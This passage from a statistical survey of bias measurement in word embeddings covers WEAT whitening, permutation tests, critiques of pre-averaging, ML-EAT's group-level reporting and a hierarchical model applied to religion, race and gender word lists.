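2. Subtract μ from the vector *x* of each word in the test, which removes the direction that all vectors share.
3. Find the directions in which the reference vectors vary, and divide the word's position along each by the standard deviation in that direction.
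4. Return to the original axes and run WEAT as usual.

The second and third steps and the return to the original axes together compute *z* = Σ^(−1/2)(*x* − μ). Suppose the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A centred vector that extends 20 units along the first and 2 along the second becomes (2, 2), so the first direction no longer dominates the cosine. ZCA moves the vectors less than any other transformation that equalizes the variance in this way. Whitening reduced the mean cosine to 0.04 or less in all seven models.

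### Whether the whitened score is the truer one

Ono and colleagues ran the ten standard WEAT tests on each model before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it, so 31% changed status. Some effects also reversed direction:

| Model | Test | *d* before | *d* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 | Mental and physical diseases, temporary and permanent | −0.01 | 1.55 |
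| GPT-2 | Résumé names, pleasantness | 0.94 | −0.33 |
| BERT | Science and arts, male and female words | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| GloVe | European-American and African-American names (32 per list), pleasantness | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| word2vec | Mathematics and arts, male and female words | 0.97 | 0.09 |

Eight of the 12 results that lost significance were about race. Ono and colleagues don't know why, but word frequency may be a reason, since many of the names are rare.

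Counting changes in significance is a rough measure. In GPT-2, the effect for mathematics and arts went from −0.58 to 0.69, but it counts as stable because neither value was significant. There may also be fewer than 70 separate results. The two tests on résumé names should use different attribute words, yet in GloVe both give 1.32 before whitening and 0.81 after, and in word2vec they also match exactly. Presumably the program used the same lists twice. Leaving out the duplicate test would still give 20 changes in 63 results, or 32%.

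A large change doesn't show which score is right. Ono and colleagues support whitening with associations that nobody disputes, such as the preference for instruments over weapons. Whitening recovered that preference in GPT-2, which is encouraging. But it reduced the same effect from 1.47 to 0.15 in a version of RoBERTa trained to tell sentences apart, so by this standard it made that model worse.

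The better evidence comes from benchmarks in which people rated the similarity of pairs of words (WordSim-353 and SimLex-999) or sentences (STS-B). If whitening improves the cosines, the cosines should agree more closely with these ratings. The next table gives the rank correlations between the two before and after whitening, along with the number of WEAT results that gained or lost statistical significance. "Contrastive" marks the two models trained to tell sentences apart.

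| Model | Mean cosine before | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | STS-B | Changed WEAT results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.26 → 0.62 | 0.10 → 0.41 | 0.43 → 0.60 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.27 → 0.46 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 1 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0.41 → 0.47 | 0.63 → 0.58 | 5 |
| Contrastive RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.81 | 3 |
| Contrastive BERT | 0.386 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.84 → 0.79 | 4 |
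| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 1 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.71 → 0.68 | 3 |

The case for whitening is strong for GPT-2. Its original cosines were almost unrelated to human judgments on SimLex-999, so a WEAT score based on them deserves little trust. This also casts doubt on Guo and Caliskan's finding that GPT-2 was the least biased of their four models. In Ono and colleagues' tests, whitening raised GPT-2's effect for flowers and insects from 0.25 to 1.13, about the same as BERT's 1.10, so the low original score probably reflected the geometry of the embedding space rather than weak associations.

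For word2vec and the two contrastive models, the benchmarks give no such reason to prefer the whitened scores. After whitening, these models' agreement with human ratings of words either hardly changed or rose in some cases and fell in others, and their agreement with ratings of sentences fell. Yet 10 of the 22 changes in significance occurred in these three models. In word2vec, whitening almost eliminated the stereotype about mathematics, although it didn't make the cosines clearly better or worse at representing meaning. Similarity ratings are also an indirect check, because a benchmark of ordinary word pairs can't show whether whitening improves the vectors for people's names.

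The result of whitening may also depend on the reference text and on a small constant that Ono and colleagues add to each variance to keep the calculation stable. They tested no alternatives to either. They recommend reporting the original and whitened scores together. The link between names and careers would pass that check in both static embeddings, where whitening lowers *d* from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe and from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec.

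## Testing whether a score could be due to chance

Any 16 words differ in their association scores, so any division of them into two lists leaves some gap between the lists' averages. WEAT includes a permutation test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps from other divisions of the same words. Most papers report the test's *p*-value next to *d*.

### The permutation test

The test has four steps:

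1. Calculate the association score of every target word, and from these the test statistic S.
2. Put all the target words into one pool.
3. Divide the pool into two equal lists in every possible way, and calculate S for each division.
4. Count the divisions with a higher S than the original one. Their share of the total is the *p*-value.

With eight words per list, there are 16! / (8! × 8!) = 12,870 divisions. The four-word example with *he*, *man*, *she* and *woman* has only six, with test statistics of 1.7, 0.5, 0.1, −0.1, −0.5 and −1.7. The original division has the highest value, so *p* is 0 by the published formula. A common correction also counts the original division, which gives 1/6, or 0.17. This is the lowest corrected *p* possible with four target words, so the result can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 however strong the stereotype is.

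Reshuffling only regroups the same words, so the standard deviation of all their scores doesn't change. Ranking the divisions by S therefore gives the same order as ranking them by *d*, and the *p*-value is the same for both.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write that the procedure randomly permutes the attribute words, but their formula permutes the target words. The software for rerunning the original tests follows the formula. Lowe documents this package in *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* and states that the attribute words stay fixed.

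Longer target lists need a smaller effect to reach significance. The last column below is approximate and assumes roughly normal scores, with *n* − 1 as the divisor in *d*:

| Target words per list | Possible divisions | Typical *d* from random division | *d* needed for one-sided *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 924 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 601 million | 0.35 | 0.58 |
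| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 32 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.25 | 0.41 |

For the longer lists, programs draw a random sample of divisions, which makes the *p*-value uncertain. *Replication Replication*, a worked example for Lowe's package, uses 1,000 random divisions per test. It runs the test on mental and physical diseases twice and gets *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.001. It also prints a *p*-value of 0 for several tests, which means only that none of the 1,000 divisions scored higher than the original. Sampling is unnecessary with lists of eight, because a computer can go through all 12,870 divisions in moments.

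The table also shows that *p* adds little information once *d* and the length of the lists are known. An effect size of 1.06 with eight words per list should give a *p*-value of about 0.014, whatever the words are. For mathematics and arts, which had this effect size, the 2017 paper reports 0.018 and the rerun 0.008.

### What the *p*-value covers

A low *p*-value means that, given these attribute words and these vectors, few other ways of dividing the target words into two groups would separate them as well. If flowers and insects were mixed together along the scale from unpleasant to pleasant, the *p*-value would usually be high.

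The test reshuffles only the target words. Other attribute words, other sentences in a contextual model, or another training run might give a different result. George and colleagues got different results when they retrained GloVe. Vallebueno and colleagues make a similar point about rare words, since reshuffling names doesn't show how few sentences each name's vector is based on.

The test also doesn't measure variation among people. In a psychological experiment, a low *p*-value suggests that other participants would show the same effect. Word vectors don't preserve differences between writers, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that their *p*-values have an "entirely different" meaning from those of the IAT.

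Comparing two models' *p*-values cannot establish that the models differ. With eight words per list, effect sizes of 0.85 and 0.80 fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, although they are almost equal.

### The objection to pre-averaging

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that the test is misleading even on its own terms, because it treats averages as if they were the data. Each association score summarizes many cosines (16 of them when the attribute lists have eight words each), and the test sees only the scores. They give two reasons why this matters:

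- Averages hide the sample size. Ten successes out of 20 and two out of four are both 50%, but the larger sample is better evidence.
- Averages vary less than the values behind them, so pre-averaging "tends to manufacture false confidence".

To demonstrate this, they simulated an embedding without bias, using two target lists and two attribute lists of eight words each. They drew all 256 cosines from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, as for neutral words, so any difference between the lists is noise.

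They then picked out an unusual case with a test statistic of 0.39 and an effect size of 1.27. The permutation test gave it a two-sided *p*-value of 0.0086, which would normally count as strong evidence. Yet a plot of the individual cosines showed no clear pattern, only a few outliers.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks because it was chosen for being unusual. A *p*-value of 0.0086 means that about 111 of the 12,870 divisions are at least as extreme, so anyone who searches will find one. Even a valid test must produce some false alarms, so the test is faulty only if it produces more than it should.

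They next tested the raw cosines instead of the averages. For the first attribute list, the two groups of target words differed with a *p*-value of 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.061. For the second list, the *p*-value was 0.22. They describe 0.02 as more than ten times the permutation result, but it is only 2.3 times 0.0086. They also tested each attribute list separately, whereas WEAT combines the two, so each of their tests covers only part of the difference.

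Testing the combined difference on the raw cosines gives nearly the same result as testing it on the averaged scores. Each association score is the difference between two averages of eight cosines, so if a single cosine has a standard deviation of 0.08, a score has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √(2/8) = 0.04. The gap between two averages of eight scores has a standard error of 0.04 × √(2/8) = 0.02. Calculated from the raw cosines, the gap combines four averages of 64 cosines each, and its standard error is 0.08 × √(4/64), which is also 0.02. Averaging reduces the variation but also leaves correspondingly fewer data points, so it does not make the *p*-value too low when the cosines are independent.

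The objection is stronger against *d* as a measure of size. Few readers would guess from the example's effect size of 1.27 that the gap is only 0.39 / 8, or about 0.05 on the cosine scale.

### Recalculating the 38%

In a larger simulation, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak repeated the random draw 10,000 times and reported that around 38% of the samples had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. If that figure is right, more than a third of unbiased embeddings would appear to have a very large bias. They gave the same percentage in their 2023 preprint.

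The standard formula does not give this result. The following check is a new calculation and does not come from the literature. It needs only the two numbers worked out above:

1. The association scores have a standard deviation of 0.04.
2. The gap between the two lists' averages has a standard deviation of 0.02.
3. The effect size is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so under the null model *d* has a standard deviation of about 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5.

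An effect size of 1.27 is therefore about 2.5 standard deviations from zero. A normal curve puts 1.1% of samples that far out in either direction. An exact calculation, which allows for the denominator varying from sample to sample, gives 0.6% with *n* − 1 as the divisor and 0.8% with *n*. The true figure is close to the 0.86% from their permutation test and far from 38%.

The *p*-value of 0.01 that the same simulation gives for the test statistic of 0.39 also points to an error. Since 0.39 and 1.27 describe the same sample, and *d* is the gap on a different scale, the two values should be about equally rare. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak attribute the mismatch to the test statistic's much narrower distribution, which they say makes significance easy to reach. But a narrower distribution doesn't make extreme values more common.

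The scale on the plot of simulated effect sizes runs up to 5. Since *d* can't exceed 2 here, some of the simulated values must have come from a different formula.

The size of the discrepancy suggests which one. For 38% of samples to lie beyond 1.27, *d* would need a standard deviation of about 1.45, which is 2.9 times the correct value. The program may have divided by the standard error of a list's average (the standard deviation over √8) instead of the standard deviation. That would make the denominator too small by a factor of √8, or 2.83, and put about 39% of samples beyond 1.27. The printed article doesn't include the program, so this explanation is a guess. The original 1.27 seems to be correct, because a gap of 0.049 divided by 1.27 implies a standard deviation of 0.038, close to the expected 0.04.

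Results from real word vectors also fit the recalculation. *Replication Replication* reports an effect size of 1.24 and a one-sided *p*-value of 0.005 for the test on science and arts, which has eight words per list. If chance produced an effect size of 1.27 or more in either direction 38% of the time, the one-sided *p*-value should be near 0.2.

### Chance in the attribute words

The simulation treated all the cosines as independent, which favours WEAT. In a real embedding, an attribute word may be close to a whole group for reasons unrelated to the concept it represents. *Gift*, for example, is one of the pleasant words in the test on flowers and insects, and it may lie near most of the 25 flowers because people give flowers as presents. Those flowers would then all get higher scores, and the permutation test would count each one as separate evidence, although the increases share a single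 cause.

A small change to the null model shows how much this matters. Each attribute word gets its own chance affinity, which makes it closer to one target group than to the other. The affinities average zero, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.05. Across all possible attribute words, neither group is closer to either concept, but any particular selection will favour one group a little.

With eight words in each list, these affinities add a second source of variation to the gap:

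- The independent noise contributes a standard deviation of 0.02, as before.
- The affinities contribute 0.05 × √(2/8) = 0.025.
- Together they give √(0.02² + 0.025²) = 0.032.

The permutation test recognizes only the 0.02, because reshuffling the target words breaks up the groups that the affinities favour. The gap is therefore 1.6 times as variable as the test assumes. In general, with *n* words in each target list, affinities with standard deviation τ and noise with standard deviation σ, the factor is:

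√(1 + *n*τ² / (2σ²))

This is how often a test at the 5% level would then report a bias that exists only in the selected attribute words:

| Target words per list | One-sided test, as in WEAT | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 20% |
| 25 | 25% | 41% |
| 32 | 27% | 46% |

With eight words per list, a two-sided test gives a false alarm one time in five instead of one in twenty. Longer target lists make the problem worse, because they average out the noise but not the affinities. Adding attribute words doesn't change the false alarm rate, because it shrinks the chance gap and the noise in the same proportion.

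The permutation test correctly detects that the target lists differ in their similarity to these particular attribute words, so in one sense these results aren't false alarms. It is a mistake, though, to conclude that the lists differ in their association with pleasantness, or with careers, in general. Papers almost always draw that general conclusion, so the concern behind the pre-averaging objection still holds in this form, even though the 38% figure does not.

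One remedy is to run a second test that reshuffles the attribute words and keeps the target lists fixed. In the model above, this test would have the correct error rate of 5%, because reshuffling accounts for how much the affinities vary between attribute words. A cautious researcher could report both *p*-values and rely on the higher one. Another check is to replace the attribute lists with many pairs of random lists of similarly common words and see how often they give a *d* at least as large.

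Lowe's bootstrap resamples all four lists of target and attribute words with replacement, 300 times by default, and recalculates the difference each time. In *Alternative Statistics*, another worked example for the package, the difference between flowers and insects is 0.155, with a 95% interval from 0.082 to 0.207. The interval is wide but well above zero, so the preference for flowers doesn't depend on a few lucky attribute words. The 0.155 isn't on the same scale as WEAT's gap, which is 0.090 for these words (a test statistic of 2.238 divided by 25). According to the documentation, the bootstrap uses a different statistic from the original paper. It probably averages the vectors before taking cosines.

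Even if each of the ten original tests had a 25% chance of a false alarm, all ten would give one only about once in a million attempts, provided the tests were independent. They aren't fully independent, because several share the same pleasant and unpleasant words, and the two tests on school subjects use similar gender words. Chance is still a poor explanation for the whole set, but it is a more serious possibility for a single new test with eight words per list and a *p*-value of 0.03.

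Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak extend their objection to MAC's paired t-test, where the data points clearly overlap. The test on religion compares 45 average distances before and after debiasing, one for each pairing of 15 target words with three attribute lists. But those lists contain only 11 attribute words in total. If debiasing moves *terrorist*, the distances from all 15 target words to the list containing it change together, and the t-test treats them as 15 independent changes. The reported *p*-value of 3 × 10⁻⁷ is therefore probably too low.

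### How many examples a claim of bias needs

Research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, sets a much stricter standard. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) argues that any bias measured on a sample is an estimate and needs a confidence interval. The paper derives one from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to be from its true mean.

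The example is a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and which may assume that doctors are men and nurses are women. Suppose it is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that match such stereotypes. To be 95% confident that this difference isn't zero, the number of test sentences must satisfy:

*n* > (2σ² + 2*C*δ / (3γ)) × ln(2 / 0.05) / δ²

Here δ is the observed difference of 0.05, *C* is the highest possible cost of an error (1), γ is the share of the smaller group (0.5) and σ² is the variance of the individual contributions to the estimate. Ethayarajh sets σ² to its maximum of 4. This makes the bracket 8.07 and the logarithm 3.69, so *n* must exceed 11,903. WinoBias, the largest dataset of this kind at the time, had 3,160 sentences, which would be enough only for a difference of at least 9.75 points.

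Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak cite 11,903 as the number of target words needed for a 95% confidence interval, and reject the method because no word list is nearly that long. They prefer a hierarchical model, which estimates the uncertainty from the words available. But the 11,903 figure applies to sentences given to a classifier, not to target words, and rests on very cautious assumptions.

The variance reaches 4 only if the program gets every sentence wrong, in which case there could be no difference in accuracy. If it gets about 30% of them wrong, the variance is 1.2 and the formula requires about 3,600 sentences. An ordinary test for the difference between two percentages would require about 1,300.

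Ethayarajh's own experiment suggests that the intervals are too wide. It used sentence pairs from ten genres, such as fiction and travel writing, and measured whether human annotators disagreed more often in one genre than in the others. The true differences were known, and the 95% intervals contained them every time, even with samples of only 100. There were 20 runs for each genre, so exact 95% intervals would have missed the true difference about ten times. The wider intervals are safe, but they require more data than necessary.

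For word embeddings, the same inequality requires a much smaller sample, because association scores vary much less than right and wrong answers do. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 within each list and stay between -0.3 and 0.3, detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 50 target words in total, the size of the test on flowers and insects. This calculation still assumes that the words are independent and ignores the choice of attributes.

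Ethayarajh also points out that an estimate of zero doesn't prove that there is no bias, and this applies to WEAT. If the words in one target list really score higher on average than those in the other, by one standard deviation of the scores within a list, a test with eight words per list would miss that difference about four times in ten. A debiased embedding whose *p*-value has risen above 0.05 may therefore still contain a stereotype that the test is too small to detect.

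## Reporting associations by group and by word

WEAT's effect size doesn't show which attributes each group of target words is more closely associated with, but two other methods can. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe's Multilevel Embedding Association Test (*ML-EAT*) splits WEAT into a separate result for each group. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak use a hierarchical model to estimate each target word's associations together with the overall averages.

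### The three levels of ML-EAT

Level 1 is the ordinary effect size *d* with its permutation test.

Level 2 measures which attribute list a single group *T* leans towards. For each attribute word *x*, it averages the cosines with all the words in the group:

u(*T*, *x*) = mean of cos(*t*, *x*) over all *t* in *T*

It then compares the two attribute lists:

*d*(*T*) = (mean of u(*T*, *a*) over *A* − mean of u(*T*, *b*) over *B*) / (standard deviation of u(*T*, *x*) over all words in *A* and *B*)

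A positive value means the group is more strongly associated with list *A*. The *p*-value comes from reshuffling the attribute words, whereas WEAT's comes from reshuffling the target words. If the group contains only one word, the Level 2 score is the same as the WEFAT score. In the earlier four-word example, *he* had cosines of 0.6 and 0.7 with *boss* and *architect*, and 0.2 and 0.1 with *nurse* and *receptionist*. The two means differ by 0.5 and the four cosines have a standard deviation of 0.29 (with *n* − 1 as the divisor), so the Level 2 score is 1.70.

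Level 3 reports the mean and standard deviation of the raw cosines for each of the four pairings of a target group with an attribute list. Only this level shows how large the differences are before standardizing.

Wolfe and colleagues treat a group as leaning towards a list if its Level 2 effect size is at least 0.2 and statistically significant. This gives nine possible patterns, which fall into four types:

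- *Divergent*: the groups lean towards different lists (two patterns).
- *Uniform*: both groups lean towards the same list (two patterns).
- *Singular*: only one group leans towards a list (four patterns).
- *Non-directional*: neither group leans towards a list (one pattern).

Most readers who see a high *d* probably picture the divergent pattern, with flowers on the pleasant side and insects on the unpleasant side.

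### The ten original tests, group by group

Wolfe and colleagues reran the ten tests from the 2017 paper on the same GloVe embedding. Each pair of cosines in the table gives the group's mean similarity to the first attribute list, then to the second. An asterisk marks a significant lean, and all ten values of *d* are significant.

| Test | Attribute words per list | *d* | Lean of first group | Lean of second group | Cosines of first group | Cosines of second group |
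|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 | 0.60* | −0.69* | .10, .06 | .08, .13 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 25 | 1.53 | 1.15* | −0.59* | .11, .05 | .12, .16 |
| European-American and African-American names (32 per list), pleasant and unpleasant | 25 | 1.40 | 0.46 | −0.31 | .12, .09 | −.01, .00 |
| Résumé names, pleasant and unpleasant | 25 | 1.49 | 0.35 | −0.39 | .11, .08 | .00, .01 |
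| Résumé names, pleasant and unpleasant | 8 | 1.28 | 1.12* | 0.63 | .18, .10 | .02, .00 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 8 | 1.81 | 0.31 | −1.39* | .18, .16 | .09, .23 |
| Mathematics and arts, male and female words | 8 | 1.05 | 0.38 | −0.33 | .10, .09 | .23, .24 |
| Science and arts, male and female words | 8 | 1.23 | 0.83* | −0.05 | .15, .11 | .22, .22 |
| Mental and physical diseases, temporary and permanent | 7 | 1.38 | −0.65 | −1.20* | .24, .29 | .18, .32 |
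| Young and old people's names, pleasant and unpleasant | 8 | 1.21 | 1.09* | 0.94* | .20, .11 | .07, .02 |

Old people's names lean towards the pleasant words almost as strongly as young people's names do, so the *d* of 1.21 doesn't mean that GloVe associates old age with unpleasantness. In the test with a *d* of 1.53, instruments lean towards the pleasant words and weapons towards the unpleasant ones.

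The result for mathematics and the arts comes from tiny differences. On average, mathematics words are closer to male words by .01, and arts words are closer to female words by .01. Because the paper rounds to two decimals, each difference could be anything from almost 0 to almost .02. Neither difference is significant, but *d* is 1.05, because the levels divide by different spreads. Level 1 divides by the spread among the school subjects, and the subjects in the two lists have fairly distinct scores. Level 2 divides by the spread among the gender words, which differ from one another by much more than .01.

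The raw cosines show that GloVe places the arts closer than mathematics to both genders. With the male words, the arts words have a mean cosine of .23 and the mathematics words only .10, so the common description of mathematics as closer than the arts to men is wrong. The WEAT score reflects only that the difference between arts and mathematics is slightly greater with the female words. Weapons are likewise slightly closer than instruments to the pleasant words (.12 against .11).

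For names and careers, the gap between the groups is .16, with .02 coming from male names and .14 from female names. In GloVe, women's names are clearly closer to family than to career, while men's names are about equally close to both.

None of the eight social tests is divergent in GloVe. Wolfe and colleagues call for descriptive reporting because discussions of WEAT often suggest divergence. But their appendix shows that one social test is divergent in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, where male names lean significantly towards career words (1.52) and female names significantly towards family words (−1.37). This is the only divergent result of the ten in Google News, since insects and weapons no longer lean significantly towards unpleasant words. The gap between male and female names (.17) and *d* (1.89) are almost the same as in GloVe, but the gap is split differently, with male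 names contributing .10 and female names .07.

A small *d* can also occur when both groups lean strongly in the same direction. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the career test gives a *d* of only 0.08, but male and female names both lean towards career words, at 1.31 and 1.30. The mean cosines at Level 3 are all .97 or .98, which is a reason not to make much of this result. In CLIP, a model for text and images, adding a prompt changed *d* for pictures of White and Black people from 1.05 to −1.20, but both groups leaned towards unpleasant words with and without the prompt.

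### Other ways to divide the same gap

Level 2 compares the attribute lists within each target group. The same four mean cosines can also be used to compare the target groups within each attribute list, which may give a different result. In GloVe, career words are closer to male names than to female names (.18 against .09), and family words are closer to female names than to male names (.23 against .16), so the career test is two-sided when divided by attribute. Neither division is more correct, because one shows which concept a group's names are closer to and the other shows which group's names a concept is closer to. A researcher should decide which of these matters before choosing a pattern to report.

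For race, the other division shows that European-American names are closer than African-American names to both the pleasant words (.12 against −.01 in the largest test) and the unpleasant words (.09 against .00), a pattern that Level 2 hides. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that African-American names are too rare in the training text to have acquired many associations, and that more representative text would help more than deleting offensive passages. That is plausible given the evidence on word frequency in tweets, but they did not count how often the names occur.

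A cosine of .00 is also hard to interpret without a baseline, and Level 3 doesn't supply one. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* had already divided WEAT into parts that do. With all vectors scaled to length 1, its score for one group *X* and one attribute list *A* is:

g(*X*, *A*) = (average of *X* − average of all names) · (average of *A* − average of all attribute words)

"All" refers to a large reference set. The paper took its names from US Social Security records and its attribute words from the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words. The score is zero if the group is no closer to the list than expected from how close the group is to attribute words in general and how close the list is to names in general. The gap in WEAT is then a sum of four such scores:

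gap = g(*X*, *A*) + g(*Y*, *B*) − g(*X*, *B*) − g(*Y*, *A*)

A large gap may come from strong associations in the first two terms, unusually weak ones in the last two, or both. An African-American name with a cosine of .00 could still have a positive or negative score on this scale.

### "No association" on eight words

A singular or non-directional pattern requires at least one group to have no lean, and ML-EAT treats a non-significant result as no lean. Schröder and colleagues note that WEAT can confirm a stereotype but "cannot prove the opposite". Likewise, a non-significant result at Level 2 does not prove that a group has no lean.

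Which groups get the label depends largely on the length of the attribute lists. The same calculation as for WEAT's permutation test shows that a lean must reach about 0.47 to be significant with 25 words per list, 0.82 with eight and 0.88 with seven. Every label in the table fits these thresholds, and the minimum effect size of 0.2 never changes a label. Flowers count as pleasant with a lean of 0.60 in a test with 25 words per list, while African-American names count as having no association with a lean of 0.63 in the test with eight. European-American names just miss the threshold in the largest test, at 0.46.

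The two divergent tests in GloVe are among the four with 25 attribute words per list. If the same leanings had come from lists of eight words, the test of flowers and insects would be non-directional, and the test of instruments and weapons would be singular. The finding about social tests would still hold if every test used the lower threshold of 0.47, since none of the eight would become divergent. But two would change from singular to uniform, because African-American names would count as leaning towards pleasant words and mental illnesses as leaning towards permanence.

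Tests with short word lists also miss real associations. If a group is closer to one concept than to the other by half the standard deviation of the attribute words within a list, a test with eight words per list would miss this about three times in four, and a test with 25 words nearly half the time. The divergent pattern is even harder to detect because both groups have to pass the test. If each has a one in four chance of passing and the two results are independent, both pass only about 6% of the time. Wolfe and colleagues write that a list needs at least eight words to represent a concept adequately, but the test on diseases has six targets and seven attributes per list.

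A better report would replace the label with an interval for each group's lean. A wide interval around zero would show that the test is uninformative, and a narrow one would be evidence that the group has little or no lean.

### Mathematics, the arts and gender by decade

The labels matter most when researchers use embeddings to study history. Wolfe and colleagues applied the mathematics and arts test to the 1810s through the 1990s in HistWords, a collection of embeddings with one for each decade of English-language books. *Math*, *calculus* and *symphony* had no usable vectors in several decades, so the researchers replaced them with *mathematics*, *calculation* and *music*.

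Judging by *d* alone, the stereotype had almost disappeared by about 1960, when the effect size was 0.07, and then returned to 1.25 in the 1990s, a level not seen since the 1920s. Level 2 gives a different history:

- From the 1810s to the 1930s, the arts leaned significantly towards female words in every decade.
- Mathematics leaned significantly towards male words only in the 1900s.
- From the 1940s onwards, neither subject had a significant lean.

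In the 1990s, mathematics leaned towards male words by 0.38 and the arts towards female words by 0.18. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the pattern of bias did not really change in the later decades, and that *d* alone would mislead a historian.

The 1990s were not a return to the 1920s, when the arts had a clear female lean, but the associations did change after 1960. Around 1960, mathematics and the arts hardly differed in their association with these gender words. In the 1990s they did differ, since an effect size of 1.25 with eight subjects per list has a *p*-value below 0.01. The non-directional label is the same for both periods and hides this change. The label also rests on little data. If the eight gender words in each list are an independent sample, a 95% interval for the 0.38 runs from roughly −0.6 to 1.4 on Cohen's scale, which includes both a moderate female lean and a very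 strong male one.

Neither *d* nor Level 2 tests whether two decades differ. In their study of Japanese books and magazines, Sakai and colleagues came closer by resampling, with replacement, both the gender words and the words for home, work or politics, then recalculating the score. They did this 1,000 times for each year, so every point on their curve has a distribution that shows how much the score depends on individual words. Applying the same procedure to the difference between the 1960s and the 1990s would show whether the rise in HistWords could come from a few words, but it would not account for uncertainty in the vectors.

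### A model for every target word

ML-EAT still averages over all the words in a group. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak instead treat each cosine distance between a target word and an attribute word as a data point. For religion, they use the 15 target words and 11 attribute words with which Manzini and colleagues calculated MAC, which gives 165 distances, and they add two lists of control words. An attribute can be one of four kinds, depending on the target word:

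- *Associated* attributes belong to the stereotype of the target word's own group, such as *terrorist* for *muslim*.
- *Different* attributes belong to another group's stereotype, such as *greedy* for *muslim*.
- *Human* attributes are everyday words to do with people, such as *breakfast* and *swimming*.
- *Neutral* attributes are unrelated words, such as *ballpark* and *hydroxide*.

If an embedding contains the stereotypes, associated attributes should be closer to a group's words than the other three kinds of words are. MAC can't show whether they are, because it mixes associated and different attributes and has no control words.

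The model has four lines. Let *w* be a target word and *k* the kind of attribute, and read "~" as "comes from":

distance ~ Normal(m[*w*, *k*], σ)

m[*w*, *k*] ~ Normal(M[*k*], τ[*k*])

M[*k*] ~ Normal(1, 0.3)

τ[*k*] ~ Exponential(2)

In the first line, individual distances vary around a mean that depends on the target word and the kind of attribute, so each target word has four means. The model is hierarchical because, in the second line, the target words' means for each kind of attribute vary around an overall mean M[*k*] with a standard deviation of τ[*k*].

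The last two lines are priors, which state what the researchers consider plausible before seeing the data. Under these priors, the overall means probably lie near 1, the distance between vectors at right angles, and the spread among target words averages 0.5. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak use the same priors for every word list and call them slightly sceptical because they start from no similarity. They write that the prior for the overall means covers −0.2 to 2.2 with 99.7% confidence, but three standard deviations either side of 1 is 0.1 to 1.9. That narrower range still includes any average likely to occur.

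The computer combines the priors with the distances to get a posterior distribution for each mean, which shows how probable each value of the mean is. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report the narrowest interval that contains 89% of this distribution.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak checked the model by comparing distances it simulated with the real ones. For religious words in a Reddit embedding, 90% of the real distances lay within the model's 89% intervals and 55% within its 50% intervals. (A heading in their 2023 preprint gives these shares as 89% and 49%.) The model therefore predicts about the right amount of variation. The intervals are also wide, which they take to mean that knowing an attribute's kind does little to predict its distance from a target word.

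### How a word with little data moves towards the mean

In a hierarchical model, a target word's estimate depends partly on the other target words. If the overall mean and both standard deviations were known, the estimate for a word with *n* distances would be a weighted average of the word's own mean and the overall mean M:

estimate = (*n*/σ² × word's own mean + 1/τ² × M) / (*n*/σ² + 1/τ²)

Suppose individual distances have a standard deviation of 0.2, target words' means have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the overall mean is 0.9. One word stands out, with an average distance of only 0.6 to its associated attributes. How far the model trusts this average depends on the number of attributes:

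| Associated attributes | Weight of the word's own data | Estimate | 89% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.89 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.86 |
| 12 | 75% | 0.68 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| 36 | 90% | 0.63 | 0.58 to 0.68 |

The religion lists contain only three or four associated attributes per target word, so in this example the model would discount about half of the word's difference from other words. The neutral list has more than 200 words, so a word's neutral mean would hardly move.

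This adjustment, usually called shrinkage, is sensible when most extreme averages are flukes. It protects researchers who look through 15 target words and report the most striking one from mistaking a fluke for a real association. But it also shrinks real exceptions. The model has no separate level for each religion, so it pulls *muslim* towards the average of all the religious words, including *church* and *torah*. If an embedding contained a strong stereotype about one religion and none about the others, the model would understate it when the attribute lists were short, and less so as they grew.

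### Results by list and embedding

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak ran the model on Google News, GloVe and Reddit vectors. Besides the lists for religion, race and gender, they used two of the standard WEAT tests. Their overall results before debiasing were:

| Word list | Embedding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | All three | Associated attributes not systematically closer than different ones |
| Race | Google News, GloVe | Associated attributes not systematically closer than different ones |
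| Race | Reddit | Both kinds closer than the control words, with no clear difference between them |
| Gender | Google News | Both kinds about equally close, and much closer than neutral words |
| Gender | GloVe | The same, but human attributes are as close as the stereotypes |
| Gender | Reddit | Both kinds at a distance of about 0.6, control words at about 0.9 |
| Flowers and insects | All three | Associated attributes somewhat closer, but only slightly closer than neutral words |
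| Mathematics and arts | Reddit | No systematic differences |

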